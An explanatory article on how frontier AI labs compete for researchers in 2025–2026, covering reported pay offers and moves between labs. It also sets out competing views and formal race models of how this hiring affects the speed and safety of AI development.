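# Competition for AI researchers and the race between frontier labs

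## How frontier AI labs compete for researchers

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the best capability available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its research division, Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for customers, computer chips and staff, especially the few researchers who have already built a very large model elsewhere. Since the summer of 2025, the press has reported offers to single researchers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This competition matters outside the labs because it may change how fast AI advances and how much effort goes into making it safe.

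According to Kopytoff (2025), in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*, research scientists at a frontier lab oversee the training of large general-purpose models, then adjust the trained models so that other developers can build products on them. Much of what they know comes from trial and error, such as which training data the team threw away and which experiments failed to improve the model. Few people have this experience. Aaron Sines, a specialist recruiter cited in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *스케일AI에 143억달러·팡에 2억달러 이상…기업 인수급 AI 인재 쟁탈전*, estimates that 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can develop and deploy such a model. Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* gives an estimate of fewer than 1,000.

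Capability work is research and engineering meant to make AI models more able, such as developing a better training method. Safety work aims to keep models under control, understand them and make them hard to misuse. At OpenAI, for example, a team under the researcher Lilian Weng did practical safety work, building tools that detect harmful content and methods that reduce a model's unsafe output. The two kinds of work can overlap, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is easier both to control and to sell. A researcher may also do both over a career, as Weng has.

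Poaching means recruiting someone who works for a rival. In an acqui-hire, a company pays for a start-up mainly to obtain its staff, often through a licence or an investment rather than a full takeover. In 2024, Microsoft hired two co-founders of Inflection AI and much of their team, and paid the start-up a reported $650 million. Google made a similar deal in 2025, worth about $2.4 billion, to hire the leader of the coding start-up Windsurf. A non-compete clause in an employment contract bars the employee from working for a rival for a time after leaving. A no-poach agreement is a promise between employers not to recruit or hire each other's staff. Several Silicon Valley companies had such agreements between 2005 and 2009.

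### Meta's hiring drive, June and July 2025

Meta was behind its rivals when it began the current round of bidding for researchers. Its Llama 4 model had met a tepid reception, according to Lutz (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*. Zuckerberg, the chief executive, kept a list of the people he wanted and approached them himself. He met candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

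On 12 June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, for a 49% stake. Scale AI stayed independent, but its co-founder Alexandr Wang moved to Meta with some of his staff. On 25 June, news broke that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, were going to Meta. Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, also went to Meta, and on 28 June the press reported four more departures from OpenAI. Two days later, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer and Nat Friedman, formerly head of GitHub, in charge of products and applied research. ("Superintelligence" means AI vastly smarter than people.) Zuckerberg's memo named eleven further hires, and some of that summer's recruits came from Google and Anthropic. Segye Ilbo, the source for these dates,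 notes that the sequence took less than twenty days.

In July Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple, reportedly offering him more than $200 million over several years. Pang had led the team of only 50 to 60 people that built the models behind Apple's own AI features. Three of his colleagues, Mark Lee, Tom Gunter and Bowen Zhang, followed him to Meta, while others left for OpenAI, xAI and the Canadian company Cohere. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had founded.

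OpenAI's leaders responded differently to Meta's recruiting. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote to staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said that he and the chief executive, Sam Altman, were talking day and night with people who had offers from Meta, and that the company was adjusting pay. Altman told the same researchers that Meta had failed to get its first choices and had gone "quite far down their list". His message is somewhat at odds with Chen's, since a company that had lost nobody important would have had less reason to adjust pay. According to Invezz, OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

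Apple promoted Zhifeng Chen from within the team to replace Pang and put a layer of managers between him and the researchers, most of whom had reported directly to one person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he will let people leave rather than raise their pay to match an offer from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, according to a Chinese report, 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). He argues that matching such offers would be unfair to other staff and would damage the company's culture. Anthropic still pays well by ordinary standards, and Amodei has warned colleagues that more and more people are joining for the money, according to the same report.

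Meta lost some of its recruits before the summer ended. Ethan Knight left for OpenAI in August after only a few weeks, and Avi Verma, whom Meta expected to join from OpenAI, never came, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026).

### The reported offers, and who has disputed them

Three figures from that year turn up in almost every later discussion, and they rest on different kinds of evidence.

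The claim that Meta offered $100 million signing bonuses comes from Altman, who said on his brother's podcast in June 2025 that Meta was making "giant offers" to many of his staff, "like $100 million signing bonuses", with more than that in yearly pay. Altman was losing staff to Meta, so he had reasons to describe its recruits as people who had gone for the money. People on Meta's side replied that he exaggerated by presenting the sum as typical, but they did not quite deny that anyone got such a bonus. Beyer said that he had not received one. Lutz mentions reports that the offers were very large but included no signing bonus. Axios separately reported that some offers could exceed $100 million in total pay for the first year, and people often confuse the two claims.

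WIRED reported the second figure, up to $300 million over four years for the most sought-after researchers. Axios and Lutz both repeat it without a comment from Meta, and neither names anyone who accepted a package that large. The figure may well be right about what Meta was prepared to offer, but it is not firm evidence of what anyone received.

The largest figure is a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, which Meta offered Andrew Tulloch in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. Reaching that sum assumed top bonuses and a very strong share price. Tulloch had spent eleven years at Meta before he left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. He turned the offer down but rejoined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms, according to 杨 (2026), *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, which cites the Journal's coverage. Some later accounts don't distinguish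 the offer he refused from the terms he accepted. The Russian site iXBT's headline, *Звезду ИИ-отрасли не удержал рекордный контракт на $1,5 млрд*, calls the refused offer a record $1.5 billion contract.

None of the three figures has a confirmed recipient. The closest case is Pang, who took a job for which the press reported a specific pay figure, but that sum was spread over several years and he left after seven months.

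### The raids on Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with five others. Investors put in about $2 billion at a valuation of roughly $12 billion when the company had produced little, making it one of the best-funded young AI companies. The company also brought a small group of experienced researchers together in one place, where larger companies could find them.

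Tulloch's return to Meta was an early loss for Murati's start-up. By April 2026 Meta had hired five of the start-up's founding members. The fifth was Joshua Gross, an engineer who had built its main product, Tinker. OpenAI had rehired three former employees, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, and recruited the security specialist Jolene Parish. Murati's company was meanwhile reportedly discussing new funding at a valuation of up to $50 billion, so investors do not seem to have considered the departures fatal.

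Lilian Weng's exit in July 2026 is harder to classify. Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, told colleagues in a farewell letter on 27 July that the sustained pressure had become more than her health could bear. Within days OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to lead a senior group whose work includes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to improve the training of their successors. Constantin (2026) reports both moves in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*. 虎嗅网's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) reads the letter as a wish to give up the open-ended duties of a co-founder rather than to stop doing research. If so, OpenAI gained from a resignation it may not have caused. By the same account, 13 of the company's 42 founding members had left, and two of the six co-founders remained.

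### The moves of 2026

On 25 February The Information reported that Pang, one of Meta's most expensive hires, had left for OpenAI, which had courted him for months. It was the year's first prominent move between labs.

On 19 May, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since worked on his own, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He joined the pretraining team, which runs the first and largest stage of a model's training, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026).

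Google then lost two of its most celebrated scientists within three days. On 17 June Noam Shazeer, who was co-leading Google's Gemini models, said on X that he was leaving for OpenAI. He co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He had left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot start-up Character.AI, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in an acqui-hire that brought him and part of his team back. The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* notes that his latest departure came less than two years after that deal. Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports that, according to Chen, Shazeer would lead OpenAI's research on model architecture.

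John Jumper announced on X on 19 June that he was leaving Google DeepMind after nearly nine years. He had shared a Nobel prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. Singh (2026), in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, reported that he was moving to Anthropic. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed him there.

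钛媒体 concluded that the best people were gathering at OpenAI and Anthropic and that Google had become the main source of them. The June departures fit that conclusion, but it rests on a few famous researchers, and later moves did not all follow the same pattern. In August, Zoph left OpenAI for Google and Metz left it for Meta, though both had rejoined OpenAI only that year or late the year before. Others left the large labs altogether. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August with three senior colleagues to start a company, and in September a researcher at Anthropic resigned because they feared the labs were racing to build something they might be unable to control.

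Tulloch moved again in the same week. On 9 September, Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) cited a person briefed on the matter, who said Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and assistant. The Wall Street Journal named Anthropic as his next employer. Neither Tulloch nor either company had commented when iXBT relayed that report, so his destination is less certain than those of Shazeer and Jumper, who announced their own. According to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026), he will work on the efficiency of training and of inference, which means running a finished model to answer users.

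Chinese companies recruit from the same labs. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, moved to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in February 2025 to run its work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models a company builds its products on. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent in December 2025, and by July 2026 he was in charge of all its foundation models. Tian Yonglong, who had worked at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined Tencent in mid-2026. Tencent has trouble keeping people too. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* cites Chinese press reports from late November 2026 that Pang Tianyu, whom Tencent had hired from a Singapore laboratory in February, had left after less than nine months.

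## Three views of what the competition does

People who run, study or regulate AI companies disagree about whether researchers moving between labs changes how fast AI as a whole advances, and how safely. The driver view is that bidding for researchers speeds up the race between labs, in which each lab gains from being first and so has a reason to go faster than it would alone. The symptom view is that money and chips set the speed, and the bidding only moves a fixed group of people between employers. The open-market view is that the public is safer when researchers can leave labs they distrust and careful labs can hire them. Some people hold parts of more than one view.

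### The driver view

1. New breakthroughs depend on a small number of experienced researchers, so a lab cannot reach the front by buying chips alone.
2. Labs pay most for capability work, which draws the best people into it.
3. Researchers who change labs take their know-how with them, so a lab that is behind can catch up by hiring, and more labs end up near the front.
4. A lab with rivals close behind it has little time to spare for safety.
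5. A lab that slows down anyway loses capability researchers to its rivals, which then go faster still.
6. Bidding for researchers therefore makes AI advance faster, and less safely, than it otherwise would.

The writers who come closest to this argument each supply part of it. The first premise appears in a 2025 essay by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*. According to the essay, the cost of computing power had reduced the field to five serious contenders a year earlier. Newcomers such as Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and the Chinese company DeepSeek then entered, and they claimed talent as their main advantage. Sports teams often hold their stars under long contracts, but a rival can hire an AI researcher at any time. Sequoia Capital finds it ironic that people in AI safety first popularised the idea of a race as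 something to avoid, and that the industry has since produced two, one for computing power and one for talent. It attributes this to human nature and does not ask anyone to stop racing.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, supports the third premise. Its paper *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) says that a competitor would have to spend a great deal to repeat the experiments that top researchers have learned from.

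Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why a close rival matters. A lab can "burn" its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next lab, by slowing down to work on safety. It can do this without falling behind only for as long as the lead lasts, which may not be long if everyone is racing. A lab can also drop out of the race, but the labs that stay in will go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

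The online post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* states the fifth premise most fully, though its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how the labs govern themselves. Suppose a lab stops training more powerful models because it has found a danger. Its capability researchers would then have the least to do. They often have the highest status in the company, can rally other staff behind them, and have inside knowledge that would help a rival. Managers who expect many of them to leave have a strong reason never to pause. A reader adds in a comment that staff paid partly in shares lose money if a pause cuts the company's expected profits, and recommends paying them mainly in money that would keep its value.

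None of these writers argues that high pay draws people out of safety work, so the second premise is mostly an inference. If a lab offers more money and status for capability work than for safety work, some people who could do either will choose capability work.

The lawyer Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns of the harm that people who hold the driver view fear, a "race to the bottom" in which labs develop models faster than safeguards because each wants to beat the others to market. He mentions "ever-growing pay packages" as one mark of the labs' commercial success, but doesn't claim that the pay makes them less careful. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe a similar pattern in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, based on 43 sessions they ran of a tabletop game about the development of advanced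 AI. Players tried to accumulate researchers, chips and data, and those playing companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Real companies may behave differently from people playing a game.

### The symptom view

1. The speed of AI progress depends mainly on chips and the money to buy them.
2. The labs expect an enormous prize for winning, so each will pay heavily for anything that improves its chances even a little.
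3. Few people have the experience that labs want, and higher pay cannot quickly create more of them.
4. Bidding therefore raises researchers' pay and moves them between employers, but leaves the overall pace of progress about where it was.

Anthropic's Amodei is the most prominent person to hold something like the first premise. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he still believes in his "big blob of compute" hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that models improve as developers use more computing power to train them, provided that a few other conditions are met, such as keeping the calculations numerically stable. In late 2024, he predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that by 2027 companies would aim to build $100 billion clusters of chips. The $1.5 billion package that Meta reportedly offered Tulloch is only 1.5% of that amount.

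On the second premise, Sequoia Capital argues that when the prize looks this big, companies will bid up the price of any bottleneck to "staggering levels". Epoch AI similarly argues that if the winner can automate much of human labour, the prize may be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, so a small improvement in a lab's odds would justify a very large salary.

Epoch AI also explains how a researcher can earn a hundred times as much as a colleague without being anything like a hundred times as good. It draws on the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", which occurs when one person's work reaches a very large market and employers cannot replace that person with several slightly weaker ones. A handful of models serves almost a billion ChatGPT users, so a small improvement reaches all of them. Labs also have too few chips to run every experiment they would like, so they need good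 judgement about which ones to run, and extra staff cannot easily replace it. This supports the symptom view, because a lab may have sound reasons to pay a researcher $100 million even if hiring that person barely changes the speed of the field.

The third premise is about the supply of researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading researchers had far exceeded supply. Another comment beneath *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* attributes the shortage to limited access to chips, since few people have had the chance to experiment on large clusters. If that is right, the shortage should ease as more people get access. The premise is therefore more likely to hold over one or two years than over ten, by which time high pay may also have drawn many newcomers into the field.

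Neither Amodei nor Epoch AI concludes that bidding leaves the pace unchanged. Epoch AI does say that labs may spend more on researchers than society gains from it, and compares them with high-frequency traders who pay huge sums to complete a trade slightly sooner. Someone who holds the symptom view can accept this comparison and conclude that the bidding wastes money but does not make AI more dangerous.

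### The open-market view

1. Researchers inside a lab can judge how seriously it takes safety better than outsiders can, and many of them care about it.
2. If they are free to leave, a lab that loses their trust also loses their skills.
3. Careful labs can recruit them, and other labs then copy the careful labs' practices in order to compete.
4. Freedom to leave also makes it harder for a few powerful companies to lock up scarce experts.
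5. Contracts and agreements that restrict hiring therefore remove a check on the labs.

Amodei defends the first three premises under the name "race to the top". He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic had worked for years on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, when the work had no commercial use. Some recruits gave it as a reason for joining. Amodei says he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down, and that interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. He wants other companies to copy Anthropic in this way, even though Anthropic then loses an advantage and has to find a new one.

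Amodei describes his own departure from OpenAI in similar terms. He says that trying to change someone else's vision of how to develop AI is "incredibly unproductive". He thinks it is better to leave with people you trust and build a company that others want to join, because competitors will copy what works. This argument depends on researchers being able to tell real caution from advertising. Amodei thinks they can, since they are sophisticated and "look at substance". He also has a commercial interest in the argument, because he runs the company that has gained most visibly from a reputation for safety.

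Jan Leike, a safety researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety. Fortune (2024) took his move as a sign that a commitment to safety might become more important in recruiting.

Antitrust enforcers support the fourth premise for different reasons. In June 2023, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that powerful companies might try to lock in scarce AI engineers to stifle rivals. They said it was critical that talented people "be permitted to move freely" and that non-compete clauses not hinder them. The FTC's leadership has since changed, but the agency still opposes some such restrictions. At the FTC's *Moving Forward* (2026), a workshop on non-compete clauses across the economy, deputy director Kelse Moen criticised anticompetitive agreements that reduce workers' job opportunities and bargaining power.

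The FTC's concern in both cases is competition, and neither statement claims that free movement makes AI safer. The 2023 post gives some support to the driver view, since it says that the talent a company can attract and keep may affect how quickly AI develops. The post's aim was for markets to bring out the technology's full benefits, so the FTC had no reason to treat that speed as a drawback. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could accept the post's account of the labour market and reach the opposite conclusion about free movement.

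### Where the views part

The driver view holds only if a few people greatly affect the pace of progress even when chips are scarce, whereas the symptom view holds only if others could do much the same with the same chips. Amodei has said things that support both. He gives computing power the main role, but he also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a "single digit number of people" had driven the whole field forward by realising what larger models could do. Both statements can be true if that insight was rare at first and is now common knowledge. In that case, the dispute is about whether today's labs still depend on things that only a few people know.

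The views also differ on how bidding for researchers affects the front-runner's lead. If a lab in third place hires from the front-runner, the lead probably shrinks, but it may grow if the front-runner does the hiring. The driver view assumes that know-how flows mainly from the leading lab to the ones behind, and that labs take more risks when the race is close. Researchers have studied the second assumption with formal models.

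Pay is hard to interpret. A lab may offer a researcher $100 million because it has short timelines, meaning it expects AI to match people at most intellectual work within a few years, or because it expects a winner-take-all contest, in which most of the reward goes to whoever comes first. But a lab with neither belief could make the same offer because its product has a billion users, or because it wants a rival's secrets. Epoch AI also mentions the possibility that labs misjudge how much a researcher's quality matters.

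People who hold the driver view expect competitive hiring to pull safety researchers into capability work, while people who hold the open-market view expect those researchers to gather at the most careful labs. Both could happen at once. Even the second outcome has a downside, because a lab that loses its most cautious staff has fewer people to object to what it does next.

It is also unclear whether staff are more likely to block a slowdown or to force one. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* describes how they could block one. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way to force one, a pledge by researchers to stop capability work for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier lab also sign. The pledge is conditional because a researcher who stops alone leaves everyone else racing.

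In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a milder request for the US government to support work on the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. According to the statement, each company is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The blogger Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement does not call for a change of pace now. Some signatories want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said only that the industry "may have to pace" development.

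Finally, the views differ on what would happen if labs agreed to stop hiring from each other. On the driver view, the leading lab would keep its know-how and could slow down without strengthening its rivals. On the symptom view, researchers would earn less and AI would advance about as fast as before, perhaps slightly faster if labs spent the savings on chips. On the open-market view, researchers who objected to their lab's conduct would lose their best alternative employers.

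US antitrust law treats most such agreements as illegal, so their supporters would also need a legal defence. Felstead worries that fear of antitrust action already discourages labs from cooperating on safety in other ways, such as testing each other's models or agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. These measures would leave researchers free to change jobs, so anyone proposing a restraint on hiring has to explain what it would add.

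## How hiring from rivals can change the speed of a race

A bidding war can move researchers between labs, draw new people into the field, spread know-how, and take money from other uses such as chips. The symptom view covers only the first of these effects. Some of them speed up AI progress and others slow it down. They also change how far ahead the leading lab is, which may matter more for safety than the overall speed.

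### Four effects of a bidding war

Moving a researcher changes the combined speed of two labs only if that person is more useful in one than in the other. Someone may add little to a lab where hundreds of colleagues are waiting for the same chips, and much more to a lab with chips to spare. A lab may also hire people mainly to keep them from a rival. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023), a theoretical study of acqui-hires, identifies strategic reasons for companies to hoard talent like this. Such hiring slows the field if the lab has no good use for the people it hoards.

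High pay can also bring in people who would not otherwise have worked at a frontier lab. This adds to the labs' combined speed without slowing any of them, though it may do harm elsewhere. Universities were losing AI researchers long before 2025. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that a quarter of AI researchers' moves from five top-ranked institutions were into industry. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 221 professors at North American universities took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, and one study found that innovation by their universities' graduates suffered as a result. That study covered start-ups, not frontier research. Still, if universities have fewer good people to train the next generation, the labs may later lose some of the speed they gain now.

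When a researcher joins a rival, their old lab loses a person but not the know-how they take with them, because the colleagues who stay also remember which experiments failed. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence of "learning by hiring", in which companies obtain technical knowledge by recruiting engineers from employers that have it.

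*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace the moves of AI workers among over 16,000 US companies. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested in AI, and the gain was two to three times as large as for ordinary information technology. The gain was large when recruits came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experiment, and small otherwise. Frontier labs probably fit that description, but hardly any of the companies in the study can have been frontier labs, and higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean faster research.

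Know-how also spreads without hiring. In the simulation games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, players very often stole trained models or algorithmic secrets. The prospect of losing know-how may also slow research, since a lab has less reason to pay for discoveries that will soon help its rivals.

Finally, a lab that raises pay has less to spend on chips or safety work unless investors put in more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to modelling this, although it does not deal with pay. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few companies,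 extra resources can make the outcome safer because each company then has enough for both speed and safety. If so, a bidding war for researchers that used up the extra money would remove some of that benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose that a lab's speed equals its number of researchers to the power 0.4, times its compute to the power 0.6. Doubling the researchers then makes the lab 1.32 times as fast, doubling the compute makes it 1.52 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Lab A has 200 researchers, lab B has 50, and both have the same amount of compute. B then hires 50 of A's researchers.

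| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at A | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Researchers at B | 50 | 100 | +50 |
| Speed of A | 8.33 | 7.42 | −11% |
| Speed of B | 4.78 | 6.31 | +32% |
| Sum of the two speeds | 13.11 | 13.73 | +5% |
| Speed of A divided by speed of B | 1.74 | 1.18 | |

B gains more speed than A loses because each additional researcher adds less than the one before, and B had fewer to start with. Their combined speed rises by only 5%, but A's advantage shrinks a great deal. If the labs start level and keep their original speeds, B needs almost 21 months to do what A does in 12, so A leads by nearly nine months. At the new speeds, B needs about 14 months, so A leads by about two.

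If what matters is when the first lab reaches some dangerous capability, the right measure of the pace of AI is A's speed rather than the sum. A is now slower, and work that would have taken it a year takes about six weeks longer. Moving people from the leading lab to a follower can therefore by itself delay the frontier. The driver view holds in this example only if B also gains know-how along with the people, or if pressure from B makes A hurry.

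The direction of hiring matters too. If A instead hired 25 of B's 50 researchers, A would speed up by 5%, B would slow by 24%, and the sum of their speeds would fall by 6%. A would then be 2.4 times as fast as B. These results also depend on the labs having equal compute. If A had four times as much compute as B, as well as four times as many researchers, moving 50 people from A to B would lower the sum by about 2%, because they would be moving to a lab with fewer chips.

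The exponents are illustrative and do not come from data. If researchers mattered much less, with an exponent of 0.1 against 0.9 for compute, the original move would slow A by only 3% and speed B up by 7%. With 0.8 for researchers and 0.2 for compute, A would slow by 21% and B would speed up by 74%. The sum of the two speeds is much less sensitive, rising by less than 5% for any researcher exponent between 0 and 1, with the rest going to compute. The formula also assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, and only measurement can show how far that is true.

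The same example gives a rough idea of the other three effects:

- **New people.** If B hired its 50 extra researchers from outside the two labs, A would not slow down at all. The sum would rise by 12%, and A would be 1.32 times as fast as B.
- **Know-how.** Suppose the 50 people from A also taught B methods that made it 20% faster with the same staff and chips. B would then be slightly faster than A, and the sum would be 14% higher than at the start.
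- **Money.** If both labs raised pay to keep their staff, nobody moved, and each had to give up a tenth of its compute to pay for it, both would slow by about 6%. But B could give up more than a third of its compute to pay for 50 new people and still be faster than before.

Know-how could therefore matter more than the move itself, and it is the hardest of the four to quantify. A bidding war in which nobody changes jobs would slow the race slightly, unless investors covered the cost.

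### What a smaller lead does to safety

In the example, hiring from the front-runner changed its lead far more than it changed the sum of the speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of why that could be dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team can therefore get ahead by taking fewer precautions, though this helps less when μ is high and capability counts for more.

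The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. If the winning team has a safety level of 0.7, for example, it has a 70% chance of building a working AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of its rivals, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

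Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s and the enmity between the teams is e, the second team gets at most s − Δ by winning and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. Overtaking is not worth it as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. If e is 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster, and halving the gap raises it to 75%.

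Armstrong and colleagues also compared the risk of disaster when teams know more or less about who is ahead. With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. Ignorance is always safest in the model, because a team that doesn't know it has a close rival cannot react to one. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams.

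The model does not include hiring, but one can infer from it that a follower that hires from the leader would narrow the gap Δ between them, and that the leader would then take fewer precautions. By the same formula, a leader that hires from its nearest rival would have more room for safety.

Researchers who leave a lab sometimes start a new one, and other economists disagree about whether more competitors make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. But in an earlier model by one of those colleagues, Polborn (2025), two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes all of them less reckless.

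There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they are ahead or behind in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player could make a safe move and advance one step, or an unsafe move and advance one and a half steps. Unsafe moves earned players more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players chose unsafe moves more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They were also more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one.

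This fits the idea that losing ground makes people careless. But hiring that lets a follower catch up takes pressure off the follower and puts more on the leader, so the net effect is unclear. The finding about position is also weak. The researchers had planned to test whether a higher risk of setbacks or a player's attitude to risk changed behaviour, and the results supported neither prediction. They looked at race position afterwards. In their full analysis, its effect was barely statistically significant when they took players' first moves into account and not significant when they left those moves out.

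### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how safe to be but not how long to take. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines how much faster labs go because they are competing. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each decide what share of their compute to devote to capability research. They always use 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level.

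A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chances of winning it. A lab wins 55% of the time if its two rivals arrive together a year after it, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

In Gan's main scenario, racing labs put half their compute into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profit would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. This is an extreme slowdown, with labs spending only 0.06% of their compute on capability research. They would still get through the period in under six years because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the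 period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

To explain the difference, Gan works out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the cost of receiving profits a month later, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the value at stake. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month. The cost of waiting accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates. The other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule, the hurdle is only the cost of waiting, 0.25%, because some lab wins the prize however fast they all go.

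If the prize no longer depended on speed, the labs would take 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. That would close 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the labs first took full account of the danger they created, removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two is 65%, which drops to 44% when Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

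The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, not findings about real labs. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The calculation therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other two forces cannot explain. If real labs hurry for some other reason, such as their leaders' belief that the danger is small, the calculation would wrongly attribute that speed to the contest.

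Gan lists further limits of the model. Each lab picks one research share and keeps to it, safety spending does not respond to events, and the model ignores customer revenue during the race. It compares only labs that are level, so it cannot show the effect of a lead. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, racing labs never choose the 50% share that Gan assumed, however strong the contest. The model also leaves out researchers. It assumes that speed rises with research compute to the power 0.5, which is close to the 0.6 in the worked example, but both exponents are assumptions.

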